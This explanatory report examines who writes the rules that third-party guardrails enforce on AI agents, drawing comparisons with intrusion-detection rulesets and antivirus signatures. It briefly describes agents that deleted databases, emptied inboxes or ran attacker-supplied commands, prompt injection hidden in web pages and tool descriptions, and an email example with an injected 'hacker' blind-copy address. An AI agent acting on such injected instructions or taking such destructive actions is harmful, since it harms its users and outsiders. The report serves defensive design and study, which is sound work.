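# Who should write the rules that third-party guardrails enforce on AI agents

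## AI agents, guardrails and the three kinds of rule they enforce

An AI agent is an AI model that acts by calling tools, which are functions that read something, such as an inbox, or change something, such as a bank balance. A person gives the agent a task in ordinary language. A control program called the harness sends the model the task and the results so far, executes the tool call that the model outputs, and repeats this loop until the model marks the task complete. In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collect cases in which agents emptied their users' inboxes, deleted production databases and ran commands that an attacker supplied. Some failures start with prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or message that the agent will read. An agent can also fail without an attacker, by drifting from its goal or misreading a result during a long task.

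A guardrail is software outside the model that inspects an agent's inputs, outputs or tool calls and allows, blocks, changes or escalates them. People also use the word more loosely. Krantz and Jonker (2025), in *What are AI guardrails?*, count cleaned training data and network access controls as guardrails. The narrower sense matters most for agents. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theoretical paper on runtime safety, uses this sense, treating guardrails as monitors that act on a model's proposed action before it executes.

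That program increasingly comes from a third party, a company that neither developed the model nor runs the agent. The security firm CrowdStrike made such a product generally available in its Falcon platform in December 2025 (Lapine, 2025). The product's verdicts depend on rules that someone has to write.

### One email, step by step

Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, lets a customer attach an outside guardrail. In a worked example from Microsoft's guide for developers of these guardrails, a user asks an agent to email "the customer". The agent asks which customer, and the user names John Doe. The agent looks up John Doe's address and prepares to call a tool named "Send email". The "to" field holds that address, but the blind-copy field holds a second one, under the name "hacker", at an unrelated domain. The example doesn't show how the second address got there. It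 could have come from an injected instruction or a mistake by the model.

Before the tool runs, Copilot Studio sends the guardrail a description of the planned call, including the recent conversation, the agent's explanation for choosing the tool, the outputs of earlier tools, the proposed inputs, and identifiers for the agent and the user. The guardrail must return either block or do not block, and may add a reason. Here it returns "block" because the blind-copy field contains a "noncompliant" address. The agent stops and tells the user.

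All this has to happen within one second. If no answer arrives in time, the agent sends the email by default. Microsoft's instructions for administrators describe a setting that blocks the email instead.

An address can be noncompliant only under some rule, and the interface leaves others to decide what that rule is and who writes it.

### Who supplies the parts of a verdict

An engine, a rule, a threshold and an exception all went into that verdict. The engine is the program that evaluates rules. A rule is one condition with a consequence, such as "block email to outside addresses". If a rule depends on a score instead of a simple match, a threshold sets how high the score must be to trigger the consequence. An exception exempts a person or a case from a rule. The policy is all the rules, thresholds and exceptions in force for a given agent. A ruleset is a collection of rules that an author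 releases and updates as a unit.

In CrowdStrike's product, the vendor supplies some of these parts and the customer sets others. According to CrowdStrike's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collector*, the engine compares each planned tool call with a policy that the customer has assigned. CrowdStrike's *Prompt Rules* lists many ready-made rules, including detectors for malicious prompts, leaked credentials and harmful domains. The customer sets the threshold for several of these detectors with a slider. The customer also sets exceptions. One example in CrowdStrike's *Access Rules* blocks every request that mentions a certain competitor unless the request comes from one named employee.

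The engine's design also limits the rules that anyone else can write. Copilot Studio sends CrowdStrike the conversation and the earlier tool outputs, but CrowdStrike's engine analyses only the tool's name and its inputs. A sensible rule for the email agent would be "write only to the address that the customer lookup returned". The engine receives that address but does not examine it, so no customer can enforce the rule there.

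Other systems divide the work differently. NVIDIA's *CrowdStrike AIDR integration* describes how one company's toolkit calls another company's detection policies. In *Agentao* (2026), a research system for running agents, a single policy combines fixed safety checks, restrictions for the current run, rules from the user or host, presets, and defaults attached to each tool. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) gives the customer the most control, since each request can include its own list of forbidden categories and its own sensitivity setting between 0 and 1.

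Six parties have a stake in the result.

| Party | Part in the email example |
|---|---|
| Model developer | Trained the model that proposed the call |
| Engine vendor | Built the program that checks the call and chose which data it examines |
| Rule author | Wrote the condition that the blind-copy address failed |
| Deployer | Runs the agent, switches the guardrail on, sets thresholds and exceptions, decides what a timeout means |
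| User | Asked for the email and learns that the guardrail blocked it |
| Outsiders | John Doe, who receives nothing, and the owner of the blind-copy address |

One company can fill several of these roles. Microsoft (2026) describes its own security product, Defender, performing the same check on Copilot Studio agents, so Microsoft is both the platform maker and the engine vendor. Outsiders are in the weakest position. CrowdStrike's detectors can flag a web domain, a tool or a "skill" (a packaged set of instructions for agents) published by an outsider, who may have no contract with the vendor or the deployer and may never learn why agents stopped using the product.

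### Attack rules, permission rules and conduct rules

An attack rule describes what an attack looks like. One of CrowdStrike's detectors, for example, checks the descriptions that tools give agents and flags hidden instructions, such as one to reveal the agent's confidential setup text. Such instructions are hostile whether the agent works for a bank or a school, so one competent author can write the rule for everybody.

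A permission rule sets what a particular agent may do in a particular organisation. Microsoft's announcement of its Agent Control Specification, an open format for agent policies, gives the example of an email agent that must not write to anyone outside the company. Another company may run an agent whose job is to write to outsiders. Even within one company, what an agent should be allowed to do can change from task to task. Tiffany and colleagues give the example of a tool that sends money. Calling it is proper when the user has asked for a refund to last week's payer, but is theft when the user has asked for a summary of the inbox. A fixed rule has to allow both calls or forbid both. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which describes a guardrail for agents that handle orders and refunds, adds that permission may depend on what the user has already seen or on whether the agent has tried the same operation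 before.

*Contextual Agent Security* (2025) argues that rule writers cannot foresee every context, so their rules restrict too much in some and allow too much in others. Tiffany and colleagues respond by having a language model write a new policy for each task, based on the user's request and the tools' documentation, before the agent reads anything an attacker could have tampered with. In their tests, these policies ruled out 93 to 95 per cent of attacks on one benchmark and 62 to 85 per cent on another with longer tasks, even when the attacker was assumed to have full control of the agent. The method does not check whether the request itself is harmful, so another control has to block a user's request for a scam email.

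That other control would need a conduct rule, which is a value judgement about what content or behaviour is unacceptable. The default policy of *SingGuard* (2026), a guardrail model, covers "unethical behavior" and politically sensitive content alongside cybersecurity, and operators can narrow, widen or replace it. CrowdStrike offers detectors for religion, politics and "negative sentiment". When OpenAI introduced a model that applies written policies, it gave the example of a video game forum that wants to classify posts about cheating. Technical skill helps a rule's author recognise such posts, but not decide whether the forum should allow them.

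A practical way to tell the three kinds of rule apart is by who could show that a block was mistaken. For an attack rule, any analyst who has the blocked item can do this. For a permission rule, it takes someone who knows what the deployer or user had authorised. A conduct rule can also be applied wrongly, but a complaint about the rule itself goes to whoever has authority to set the standard, and two people with that authority can reasonably disagree.

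The blind-copy address could fall under either of two kinds of rule. If the domain was on a list of known criminal domains, the guardrail enforced an attack rule, and the list's maintainer should be responsible for the entry. If the company forbids all blind copies to outsiders, the guardrail enforced a permission rule, and it doesn't matter whether the domain was listed. The verdict is the same either way, so anyone who wants to dispute it needs to know which rule the guardrail applied, but the field for a reason is optional.

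### Wrong blocks and missed attacks

A false positive is a harmless event that a rule flags or blocks. NIST's *False Positive*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, includes the version familiar from security tools: benign content that a tool classifies as malicious. A false negative is a harmful event that no rule catches. Two ratios summarise how a guardrail does on both counts:

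- precision = harmful events flagged ÷ all events flagged
- recall = harmful events flagged ÷ all harmful events

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 tool calls in a month and 20 of them are harmful. The guardrail flags 100 calls, including 18 of the harmful ones. Recall is 18 out of 20, or 90 per cent. Precision is only 18 out of 100, or 18 per cent, even though the guardrail wrongly flagged fewer than one in a hundred of the harmless calls. Because harmful calls are rare, even a small error rate on harmless ones produces more false alarms than true detections. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is misleading here because it is above 99 per cent despite the low precision, and it would be higher still if the guardrail never flagged anything.

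Krantz and Jonker explain that a low threshold catches more risks but also flags safe content, while a high one lets some risks through. The harm each error does depends on what happens after a flag. If the system blocks whatever it flags, a false positive blocks a legitimate email. If it only raises alerts, a false positive takes up an analyst's time, and too many of them lead the team to ignore the alerts.

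Both ratios can be calculated only after someone has decided which events are harmful. For permission and conduct rules, that decision depends on the policy. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGuard*, build their guardrail model around the observation that the same action can deserve different verdicts under different policies. If a vendor measures recall against its own definition of harm, the figure may be of little use to a deployer with a different policy.

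### The comparison with intrusion detection and antivirus

Security products have used rules written by outsiders for decades. A network intrusion detection system compares traffic with a ruleset and raises alerts, and antivirus software does something similar with files. Both rely heavily on signatures, which are patterns that identify known malicious traffic or files. Radack (2007), in *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems*, distinguishes systems that only detect incidents from those that also try to stop them, and notes that the organisation running the products may need to tune them.

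Agent guardrails resemble intrusion detection and antivirus products in how their rules are supplied. Proofpoint, which sells a ruleset for intrusion detection, advertises more than 72,000 rules, with 30 to 50 or more added each day and contributions from a community of rule writers. Few customers could write or check that many rules themselves. When a product also acts on its rules automatically, an author's mistake takes effect on the customer's machines before anyone there has looked at it. In 2017, a bad rule from the antivirus service Webroot flagged files belonging to Windows itself, according to Runestone Academy's security textbook. Agent guardrails also have outside rule writers, quick updates and automatic blocking, and some of the same firms sell them.

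The comparison is weaker for permissions and values, though security rulesets have never contained only attack rules. In *Re*, a message to the mailing list of Snort, a widely used intrusion detection program, Lay (2012) quotes a rule that raises an alert when someone reads a Hotmail message. The rule belongs to the class "policy-violation", and Lay says some such classes are "a bit subjective". Cisco's *Intrusion Event Details* lists "inappropriate-content" as a class alongside network trojans and denial-of-service attacks. Emerging Threats, a long-running source of intrusion rules, warns that some of its rules cover services that may be legitimate, depending on the network.

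But the Hotmail rule can be divided between an outsider, who knows what Hotmail traffic looks like, and the organisation, which decides whether to allow it. Many agent permissions can't be divided that way. Recognising an improper refund requires the order, the customer's history and any earlier authorisation, all of which the deployer holds. *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, by Burt, Maietta and Posniewski, makes a related criticism of general-purpose filters, which is that misleading financial advice or a discriminatory decision may contain no forbidden word. Their company works on AI risk, so they have an interest in the conclusion, but their examples are hard to dismiss.

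Timing also differs. An intrusion alert that arrives late can still help a team contain the intruder, but some agent actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. *What Can Be Enforced?* lists irreversible effects among the ways agents differ from the programs that classical monitoring theory was developed for.

The other main limit concerns the form of the rules. A signature specifies a pattern, and the same traffic either matches it or does not, but some agent rules are paragraphs of plain language that a second model interprets while the agent runs. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* describes the written policy as the model's "governing logic", which a team can change without retraining anything. This is convenient for authors, but it makes a rule's effect depend on the model that interprets it. *SafePyramid* (2026) tests how well models apply such policies by giving them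 a policy in the prompt and asking for every rule that a conversation violates. Feng and colleagues report that their mid-sized model judged 89.3 per cent of cases correctly on one benchmark of this general kind and 71.8 per cent on another. A deployer who keeps a policy's text but replaces the model that interprets it may get different verdicts, so an author who writes in plain language has to test the rule again with every model that will apply it.

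## How intrusion detection rules are written, paid for and maintained

Intrusion detection rules leave much less to interpretation than rules written in plain language for a model to read. Snort and Suricata, two open-source detection engines with closely related rule languages, look for exact strings, numbers and addresses in network traffic. Anyone who knows the rule language can work out what a rule will match, but not how often it will match on a particular network.

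### One rule, part by part

One rule from Emerging Threats looks for computers that run an outdated version of Java. Vermeer, Van Eeten and Gañán (2022), in *Ruling the Rules*, print it in full. These are its main parts:

| Part | In this rule | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Action | `alert` | Raises an alert and lets the traffic through |
| Traffic description | `http $HOME_NET any -> $EXTERNAL_NET any` | Limits the rule to web traffic going from the organisation's network to outside addresses, on any port |
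| Detection options | `content:" Java/1.8.0_"` and `content:!"251"` | Match a program that identifies itself as Java 1.8.0, unless the digits 251 follow |
| Alert limit | `count 2, seconds 300` | Allows each machine at most two alerts every five minutes |
| Identifier | `sid:2019401` | Distinguishes the rule from all others |
| Revision number | `rev:30` | Marks this as the thirtieth version |

Suricata's *Rules Format* also lists the action `drop`, which discards the traffic as well as raising an alert. If the engine sits in the path of the traffic, replacing one word turns a detection rule into a blocking rule. The rule's author doesn't need to know the organisation's own addresses, because the traffic description refers to them as `$HOME_NET` and the deployer enters them in the engine's settings.

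Rule authors use separate ranges of identifiers. According to Emerging Threats' *Signature ID Allocation Ranges*, numbers from 2,000,000 to 2,099,999 belong to its free rules and numbers from 2,800,000 to 2,899,999 to its paid ones. The security provider that Vermeer and colleagues studied logs the identifier and revision number with every alert, so an analyst can trace an alert to one version of one author's rule. Copilot Studio does not require a guardrail that blocks an agent's email to supply a rule identifier or revision number.

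The digits 251 stand for a single Java update, so when a newer one comes out, someone has to edit the rule or it will flag machines that are up to date. This probably explains the rule's thirty revisions. Emerging Threats created the rule in October 2014 and was still changing it in April 2020.

Vermeer and colleagues interviewed rule writers about this rule, which flags old versions of Java, and gave its record as 4,497 false positives and no true positives. Yet the rule may have worked as its author intended. Old Java is a weakness rather than an attack, and Emerging Threats files the rule under "policy" and rates its severity as informational. An organisation that wants to find its old software would count many of those alerts as correct. The interviews also covered a rule for Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw that let attackers read a server's memory. That rule looks for a suspiciously large reply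 from a server, and it had 17 true positives and no false positives. Writing it required detailed knowledge of the attack but very little knowledge of the customer.

### Cisco Talos

Talos, a research group at Cisco, writes the official Snort rules. Older Snort rules were free software, but in March 2005 Snort's founder, Martin Roesch, announced new terms on the Snort mailing list. Sourcefire, the company then developing Snort, would require a licence from any firm that wanted to redistribute its rules commercially. Users could still register to get the rules, or pay to get them as early as Sourcefire's customers did. According to another message on the mailing list, the team writing the rules ran the whole ruleset through more than 6.8 million tests each time it added a rule. The tests ran on up to 15 machines and took over four hours.

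The current terms keep the same structure. Under Cisco's *Snort Subscriber Rules License Agreement (v. 3.1)*, a subscriber pays for each sensor (a device that runs a detection engine) and gets new rules on release. Registered users pay nothing and get new rules 30 days later, but they receive changes to existing rules at the same time as subscribers. They never receive the "Limited Ruleset", announced in Snort (2015), which subscribers may not pass on to anyone. A firm that wants to build the rules into a product, or use them in a service it charges for, needs a separate commercial licence. Suwanrueangsri (2019), in *Business rule subscription*, gave the business price as 399 US dollars per sensor, and the software directory Capterra lists the same figure for one year.

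Talos also publishes a community ruleset, which is free under the GNU General Public License and has no 30-day delay. Anyone can submit a rule (Snort, 2022), but Talos decides what to accept. When the set launched, Snort (2013) asked submitters for a recording of the traffic their rule should catch or, failing that, a reference or screenshot. The download includes a list of the authors.

Customers who can't write a rule can ask Cisco Talos for one. The criteria in its *IPS/IDS Coverage & Snort Rules* favour publicly catalogued vulnerabilities from the last three years that attackers can exploit over a network and that score at least 8 out of 10 for severity. Talos makes exceptions for very serious cases, and considers uncatalogued threats if the customer supplies usable evidence. It chooses which rules to write by their "value to all of our customers", and sends requests for rules with no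 general use to a different department. Customers can also send recordings of harmless traffic that a rule flagged.

A large vendor has information that few volunteers could get. According to Cisco Talos' *Microsoft Advisories* (2026), Talos belongs to a Microsoft programme that gives it early details of vulnerabilities in Microsoft's software, which it uses to write Snort rules quickly. A volunteer who depends on the public announcement starts later.

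### Emerging Threats

Emerging Threats, now a division of Proofpoint, also has a free ruleset (Open) and a paid one (Pro), but it divides rules between them by where the research came from. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, rules from Proofpoint's own research go into Pro. Open contains rules that outsiders submit and rules that staff write from the community's research. A Pro rule can move to Open if a user submits their own rule for the same threat. The free rules come under a BSD licence, which lets people do almost anything with them.

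Proofpoint's *ETPro Ruleset Versus ETOpen Ruleset Comparison* (2021) listed more than 28,500 rules in the free set, Open, about 40 per cent of the number in Pro. It put Open's growth at five new rules a day, at most a sixth of Pro's rate. Proofpoint attributed the difference to a dedicated research team, a worldwide network of sensors and a system that ran more than a million new malware samples a day to see what they did. It advertised full quality checks for both sets.

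Organisations pay for Pro by the sensor, as they do with Talos, and firms that resell it need another licence. OPNsense's *ET Pro Telemetry edition* describes how users of the open-source firewall get Pro free if their systems send data to Proofpoint. That data may be worth more to a rule author than the fee, because it comes from networks the author cannot otherwise see.

At Emerging Threats, a writer can mark a new rule for review after 30, 60 or 90 days. The reviewer then makes the rule permanent, sets another date or disables it. Rules for catalogued vulnerabilities are exempt from this review and seldom leave the set. Emerging Threats also ships some rules disabled because they are slow or likely to cause false positives, even though their logic is valuable. Customers can choose to turn these on.

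### Bought and in-house rules at one provider

Many organisations also write their own rules. The most detailed evidence on how these compare with bought rules comes from Fox-IT, a Dutch company that monitors networks for its clients. Vermeer and colleagues did not name the company in their 2022 study, but *Ruling the rules* (Vermeer, 2023) does. The researchers collected about 130,000 rules from Emerging Threats Pro, Talos and Fox-IT's own writers, with records from 2008 to 2021. They matched these with nine years of alerts from hundreds of networks and interviewed seven of the company's analysts and rule writers.

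The rules raised 62 million alerts. Analysts in Fox-IT's security operations centre (SOC), the team that investigates alerts, thought 1.2 per cent of them worth a closer look and grouped these into 150,000 incidents. About 13,600 incidents carried some risk for the client, and 106 were attacks that had already succeeded.

Vermeer and colleagues found that 672 rules, or 0.5 per cent, raised 80 per cent of the alerts, and only 89 of them ever contributed to an incident that someone investigated. In a sample of 50 of these busy rules, about half looked for network scans and attempts to exploit known flaws, which happen across the internet every day. But 28 per cent had been quiet until a single event set them off, in some cases thousands of times in a day, so a quiet history is weak evidence that a rule will stay quiet.

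At the other extreme, 85 per cent of the rules never raised an alert. This figure may be too high, because the alert logs stop in the middle of 2018 and the records of commercial rules begin in 2018 or 2019, so a rule that a vendor wrote in 2020 could not appear in the logs. The researchers note that before the records began, vendors may have deleted some rules that had raised no alerts, which would make the figure too low. A rule that never raised an alert can still be useful, since it may describe a rare attack that no one tried on these clients.

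Of the more than 110,000 distinct sets of detection options in the rulesets, fewer than a hundred appeared in more than one author's rules. The researchers conclude that each author covers a different and limited part of the threats. However, they compared the text of the rules, and two authors can describe the same attack in different ways. An earlier controlled comparison found little overlap in the alerts themselves, which gives the conclusion some support.

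The rule writers also differed in how they maintained their rules. The researchers sampled 50 changes to each ruleset for the three kinds of update in the table.

| | Fox-IT's own | Emerging Threats Pro | Talos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules at the end of the records | 2,065 | 53,000 for Snort; 43,863 for Suricata | 12,760 |
| Average precision | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Rules kept in use with no meaningful update | 65% | 84% for Snort; 68% for Suricata | 97% |
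| Sampled updates that made a rule more specific | 36% | 0% | 30% |
| Sampled updates that fixed a bug | 4% | 0% | 30% |
| Sampled updates that put in new threat information, such as addresses | 22% | 100% | 0% |

Precision here means the share of a rule's investigated incidents that were true positives, averaged over all the rules in a set. It leaves out the 98.8 per cent of alerts that nobody investigated, so a rule can raise thousands of ignored alerts without lowering its score. Fox-IT's lead on this measure is modest, but its rules, about 3 per cent of the total, played a part in 27 per cent of all true positive incidents. The company's rule writers concentrated on serious threats to its clients that they thought the vendors had neglected, and they worked close to the analysts who handled the alerts.

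It isn't clear how much of the commercial rules' precision is due to the vendors who wrote them. According to the 2022 study, Fox-IT put commercial rules straight into production because it assumed the vendor had tested them, then filtered out the ones that caused trouble. Vermeer later wrote that the commercial sets reached their scores only because Fox-IT's team had tuned them extensively before installing them, and that their precision would otherwise have been "much lower". The two accounts are hard to reconcile on timing, but in both of them Fox-IT improved the rules it bought, so the figures of 0.68 and 0.65 reflect a skilled customer's work as well as the vendor's.

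Fox-IT put many of its own rules through a test environment first, and 26 per cent of those never left it. Among tested rules that later led to incidents, the median test lasted 11 days. Vermeer and colleagues could not establish a clear benefit from longer testing. The median was 16 days for tested rules whose incidents were all true positives, but only 21 per cent of all rules with that record had been tested.

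False positives had a clearer effect on Fox-IT's updates to its own rules. Rules with at least one false positive incident received an average of 1.74 updates that affected detection, compared with 0.88 for rules that had produced only true positives. The median wait for an update was 13 days after a false positive and more than 30 days after most other kinds of incident. Fox-IT did not edit the commercial rules, and its experience had no influence on the vendors' updates.

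Rule writers rarely deleted rules. Emerging Threats made occasional large purges, mostly of rules for attackers' servers and certificates that were out of date, and Talos removed very little. Fox-IT deleted 12 per cent of its own rules without ever having changed them, compared with at most 0.6 per cent in each commercial set. One analyst said it was safer to keep a rule because an attacker might go back to an old version of a tool.

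According to Vermeer, Fox-IT's own rules led to about four incidents a week when they were a week old, and the rate fell within several weeks. If Talos's rules age in the same way, registered users who wait 30 days for a new rule miss the period when it is most useful. The study measured this only for in-house rules, so the effect of the delay is still a guess.

All these figures come from one provider with skilled staff and its own rule writers, and a company without them would probably do worse with the same purchased rules. The study also reports that 16 per cent of incidents were false positives, about 46 per cent were true positives and only 0.9 per cent were set aside as undetermined. That leaves more than a third unexplained, which is another reason not to rely on small differences in precision.

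### What seventeen practitioners said about bought rules

Interviews at other organisations suggest that Fox-IT's experience was not unusual. *Alert Alchemy* (Vermeer, Kadenko and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 17 people who wrote or managed detection rules at nine organisations, including security firms, government bodies, a shipping company and a telecoms company. All 17 judged a rule partly by how many alerts it raised, and 16 mentioned false positives.

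Every organisation that used outside rulesets complained about their quality. One analyst found addresses in a paid ruleset that were three or four years out of date, and estimated that 99 per cent of such entries no longer pointed to anything malicious. The researchers describe the noise as a negative externality, a cost that one party creates and another bears. Vendors advertise broad coverage, and their customers pay the analysts who sort through the alerts.

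The worst example was a vendor's rule that raised an alert whenever it detected SMB1, an old version of the protocol that Windows computers use to share files. SMB1 is insecure and obsolete, but many companies still used it for ordinary work, and the vendor didn't know how many. When the SOC's systems copied the new rule into production, "it broke everything", one participant said. A colleague explained that a flood of alerts like this can bring down the SOC's database as well as overwhelm its analysts, which leaves clients with no monitoring at all.

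Customers have few ways to repair a rule they have bought. Under its licence, Cisco allows subscribers to modify rules and invites them to share their changes. But Vermeer and colleagues report that the next update overwrites customers' edits, so organisations switch off a noisy rule instead of correcting it. They then miss any real attacks the rule would have caught, and its author may never learn what was wrong.

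Rule authors learn even less from missed attacks. Unlike a false positive, a missed attack produces no alert to examine and report, so it goes unnoticed unless someone discovers it another way. Only three of the 17 participants named false negatives as a main concern, and one of those worked in incident response, which deals with missed attacks. The researchers found hardly any way for a missed attack to lead to a rule change. Vermeer calculates from the Fox-IT data that the SOC caught 99.8 per cent of true positive incidents before they became successful attacks. Vermeer is certain that undetected attacks would not change this figure much, but the logs contain no count of them.

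Testing can push writers in the same direction. One participant described testing new rules on the networks of the company's biggest customers. If a rule raised no alerts there, the team assumed it was specific enough and put it into production. A rule that matches nothing because of a mistake would also pass this test.

Some organisations avoided outside rules altogether. One ran a prevention system, which drops any traffic that matches a rule, and its researcher said a noisy ruleset would interrupt clients' business. A government body had recently moved from prevention to detection, partly because false positives were blocking legitimate traffic. The shipping company kept its system in the path of the traffic but changed error-prone rules from blocking to alerting. These cases are the most relevant to agent guardrails, which usually block.

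Two organisations wrote a separate ruleset for each client, with the client's help, and kept each to fewer than 100 rules. A team can check every rule in a ruleset this small and remove those for software the client no longer runs, but it lacks much of the general coverage that a vendor provides. Participants who used commercial rulesets compared them to "starter packs" that handled common threats, so their own writers could work on serious ones.

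The sample was small, with only seventeen people. Seven of them worked for one firm, apparently Fox-IT, so the interviews are not fully independent of the earlier study. Most of the others held senior posts. The researchers also chose people who monitor networks, which left out the companies that sell rules.

### The vendors' case for broad coverage

Rule vendors don't intend customers to enable every rule, which is a reasonable defence against the charge that they sell noise. Cisco decides which rules to enable by default based on the severity and age of the vulnerability and the kind of threat. Its standard policy covers vulnerabilities that score at least 9 out of 10 and date from the current year or the two before it, along with a few categories such as traffic between malware and its operators. A stricter policy, for customers who care less about false positives, lowers the minimum score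 to 8. The widest policy is for test environments only, and Cisco doesn't normally investigate false positives in it. Fox-IT, by contrast, enabled all its rulesets together by default. Vermeer and colleagues acknowledge that this went against official recommendations, so some of the noise in their data resulted from that choice.

Vendors can also lose customers over bad rules, so the harm is not entirely an externality. Cisco, explaining its standard policy, warns that most customers who have a bad experience with false positives, weak detection or slow performance will look at other products. Proofpoint advertises a very low rate of false positives, which it credits to its malware tests and feedback from its sensors, but it gives no figure that a buyer could compare with Fox-IT's. This competition works best on the rules that are on by default, because new customers notice those.

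Keeping a broad set of rules also makes economic sense, because a rule that never fires takes up little of anyone's time, and the one attack it eventually catches may be serious. Fox-IT's analysts saw little harm in keeping tens of thousands of such rules. They needed to write only 2,000 rules of their own because larger teams elsewhere had dealt with the common threats.

Vendors have kept adding ways to narrow the selection of rules. In December 2025, Cisco Talos' *New in Snort3* introduced controls that let a customer enable rules by severity and age, such as all those for critical vulnerabilities from the last five years. This should help a small team that has no time to tune rules individually. But selecting rules by the severity and age of a vulnerability doesn't account for what customers run, and the SMB1 rule failed because customers still had work that ran on the old protocol.

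## How antivirus verdicts are made, shared and distrusted

Most antivirus customers can't read the rules their product uses, because commercial vendors keep their detection databases closed, whereas anyone who buys Snort or Suricata rules can read them. The antivirus customer sees that the product blocked a file and what it named the threat, but not the rule behind the verdict. A company that buys an agent guardrail with ready-made detectors may likewise depend on an author whose work it can't inspect.

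### From a suspicious file to a verdict

Vendors collect suspicious files from customers' machines, other vendors and public scanning services. The best known of these services is Google's VirusTotal, where anyone can upload a file and see the verdicts of dozens of antivirus engines. IMDEA Software (2023), a Spanish research institute, reports that one year of VirusTotal data up to December 2021 covered 235 million files, or about 640,000 a day. According to *ClarAVy* (Joyce, Everett and colleagues, 2025), fully analysing one malicious file by hand can take hours or even days. Automated systems therefore have to do most of the sorting. Palo Alto Networks, for example, runs files through its own cloud service, which examines each file's contents and its behaviour when run, then classes it as malware, greyware or benign.

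Someone, or some program, must then choose how the product will recognise the file on a customer's machine. ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program that Cisco Talos maintains, lets outsiders see the options. Stevens (2017), in *Analyzing ClamAV Signatures*, looked up why ClamAV had flagged two components of the NotPetya malware as Mimikatz, a tool that extracts passwords from Windows. Running the scanner in its debugging mode printed the entry:

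`2813d34f6197eb4df42c886ec7f234a1:47616:Win.Trojan.Mimikatz-6331391-0`

The long string is a hash, a fingerprint calculated from the whole file. The number after it is the file's size in bytes, and the rest is the name that the user sees. A hash will hardly ever match a harmless file by accident, but it stops matching the malware if a single byte changes. According to ClamAV's manual, hashes are the easiest kind of signature to create but work only against malware that stays the same.

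A byte pattern is more general, because it matches any file that contains a particular sequence, even if the rest has changed. Malware authors often compress their programs to hide such sequences, so ClamAV's manual advises writing the pattern for the decompressed file. Signature writers can also combine patterns. Cisco Talos gives the example of an email worm that tries to disable several antivirus products. The signature writer creates a pattern for each attempt, then adds a logical expression that sets which patterns must be present. In the manual's notation, `0&1&2&3` requires all four. For harder cases, Cisco Talos describes signatures that are small programs, which ClamAV runs only on files that match an initial pattern.

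Commercial products add behavioural rules and machine-learning classifiers, which can catch files that nobody has analysed, but their verdicts are harder to explain. Joyce, Everett and colleagues illustrate this with an invented report on one malicious file from nine products. Six identify the malware's family correctly, though under several names. One gives only a general type of threat, one gives a score of 99 from a machine-learning model, and the last uses a rule of thumb about behaviour and names the wrong family. If the file were harmless, a score of 99 would give its maker little information with which to dispute the verdict.

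Before release, a careful vendor checks that the new rule does not flag known clean files. Boris Sharov, chief executive of the Russian vendor Dr.Web, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that a good antivirus product is two products, the one customers buy and an internal system they never see, made up of people, machines and databases, that analyses incoming files and tests for mistakes. Sharov said that some vendors with a large market share had not invested in the internal system, and that even a good collection of clean files is never complete. VirusTotal's *Antivirus Partners* describes a scheme that helps to fill the gaps, in which software makers upload their own programs and VirusTotal notifies a vendor whose engine flags one. A rule that passes these checks takes effect on customers' machines with the next update, even if it is faulty.

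### How vendors see one another's verdicts

When someone submits a file, VirusTotal shares the results with the companies whose scanners examined it. VirusTotal's *How it works* describes this as a way for them to improve their systems. A vendor that missed a file can learn that thirty rivals flagged it. Writers of intrusion rules rarely get this kind of information about the attacks they miss.

Sharing verdicts also makes copying easy. VirusTotal's *Maintaining a healthy community* (2016) told vendors not to copy one another's signatures without examining the file themselves, and required every security company that received antivirus results to contribute a scanner. The Register (2016) explained that a growing number of startups had been using the data without giving anything back. The requirement dealt with these free riders, but a company that contributes a scanner can still copy other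 vendors.

Many engines are also related because vendors license detection technology to one another, buy competitors and sell several products under different names. *MalDICT* (2023), a collection of malware datasets, found 11 products that used Bitdefender's engine to some degree, often alongside their own technology. A user who sees all 11 flag a file might count 11 independent verdicts, when much of the detection comes from one engine. Software by Joyce, Everett and colleagues, which works out a file's malware family from many products' verdicts, therefore counts related products that give the same answer as a single vote.

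Zhu and colleagues tracked how antivirus verdicts change over time in a study published in 2020. They chose 14,423 Windows programs that users had just submitted to VirusTotal for the first time, about half of which had been flagged by at least one engine. They had 65 engines rescan the programs every day for more than a year. The engines changed their verdicts about 2.6 million times. More than two thirds of these changes were part of brief reversals, in which an engine switched its verdict and soon switched back. Most changes coincided with an update to the engine, but for 15 per cent of them the engine's version and update date were the same as the day before, and the researchers had no good explanation.

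Because of this instability, a user who treated a program as malicious whenever at least one engine flagged it would have seen the verdict change during the year for 42 per cent of the programs. Requiring at least two engines to flag it reduced this to 3 per cent.

Sixteen engines fell into five groups whose members had nearly identical verdict histories. Some had an obvious connection, such as AVG and Avast, which had merged, but Microsoft and McAfee were in the same group despite being separate companies. If one engine copies another, its verdicts should show the same changes after a delay, as *A Large Scale Study and Classification of VirusTotal Reports* (2022) points out for scanners of web addresses. Zhu and colleagues looked for cases where one engine changed its verdict on a file within seven days of another making the same change. Several engines, including AegisLab and F-Secure,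 often followed others, but no engine led all the rest.

*Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (Joyce, Raff and Nicholas, 2022) cites that study as establishing that copying is widespread. Zhu and colleagues were more cautious, noting that two vendors might be reacting to the same outside blocklist at different speeds, which would produce the same sequence of events.

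Joyce, Raff and Nicholas then asked how much of the agreement between engines direct links could explain. They calculated how often each pair of 93 engines agreed across 25 million VirusTotal reports from May 2006 to May 2016. Their method gives each engine a weight and approximates each pair's agreement by multiplying the two weights. It subtracts what this explains, repeats the process on the remainder, and stops when another round would explain less than 0.1 per cent of the total. Sixteen rounds accounted for about 61 per cent of the agreement. The researchers conclude that copying, licensing and common ownership are not enough to explain the rest.

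The 61 per cent includes agreement that engines reached independently, so it is not an estimate of copying. Two competent engines will agree on an obvious piece of malware without any contact. The trend over time may be more informative. Before 2009, about half of the agreement that the method could explain came from separate, smaller groups of engines. By 2014, a single pattern across the industry had almost replaced them. The researchers suggest that vendors had begun to share information much more widely, partly through VirusTotal.

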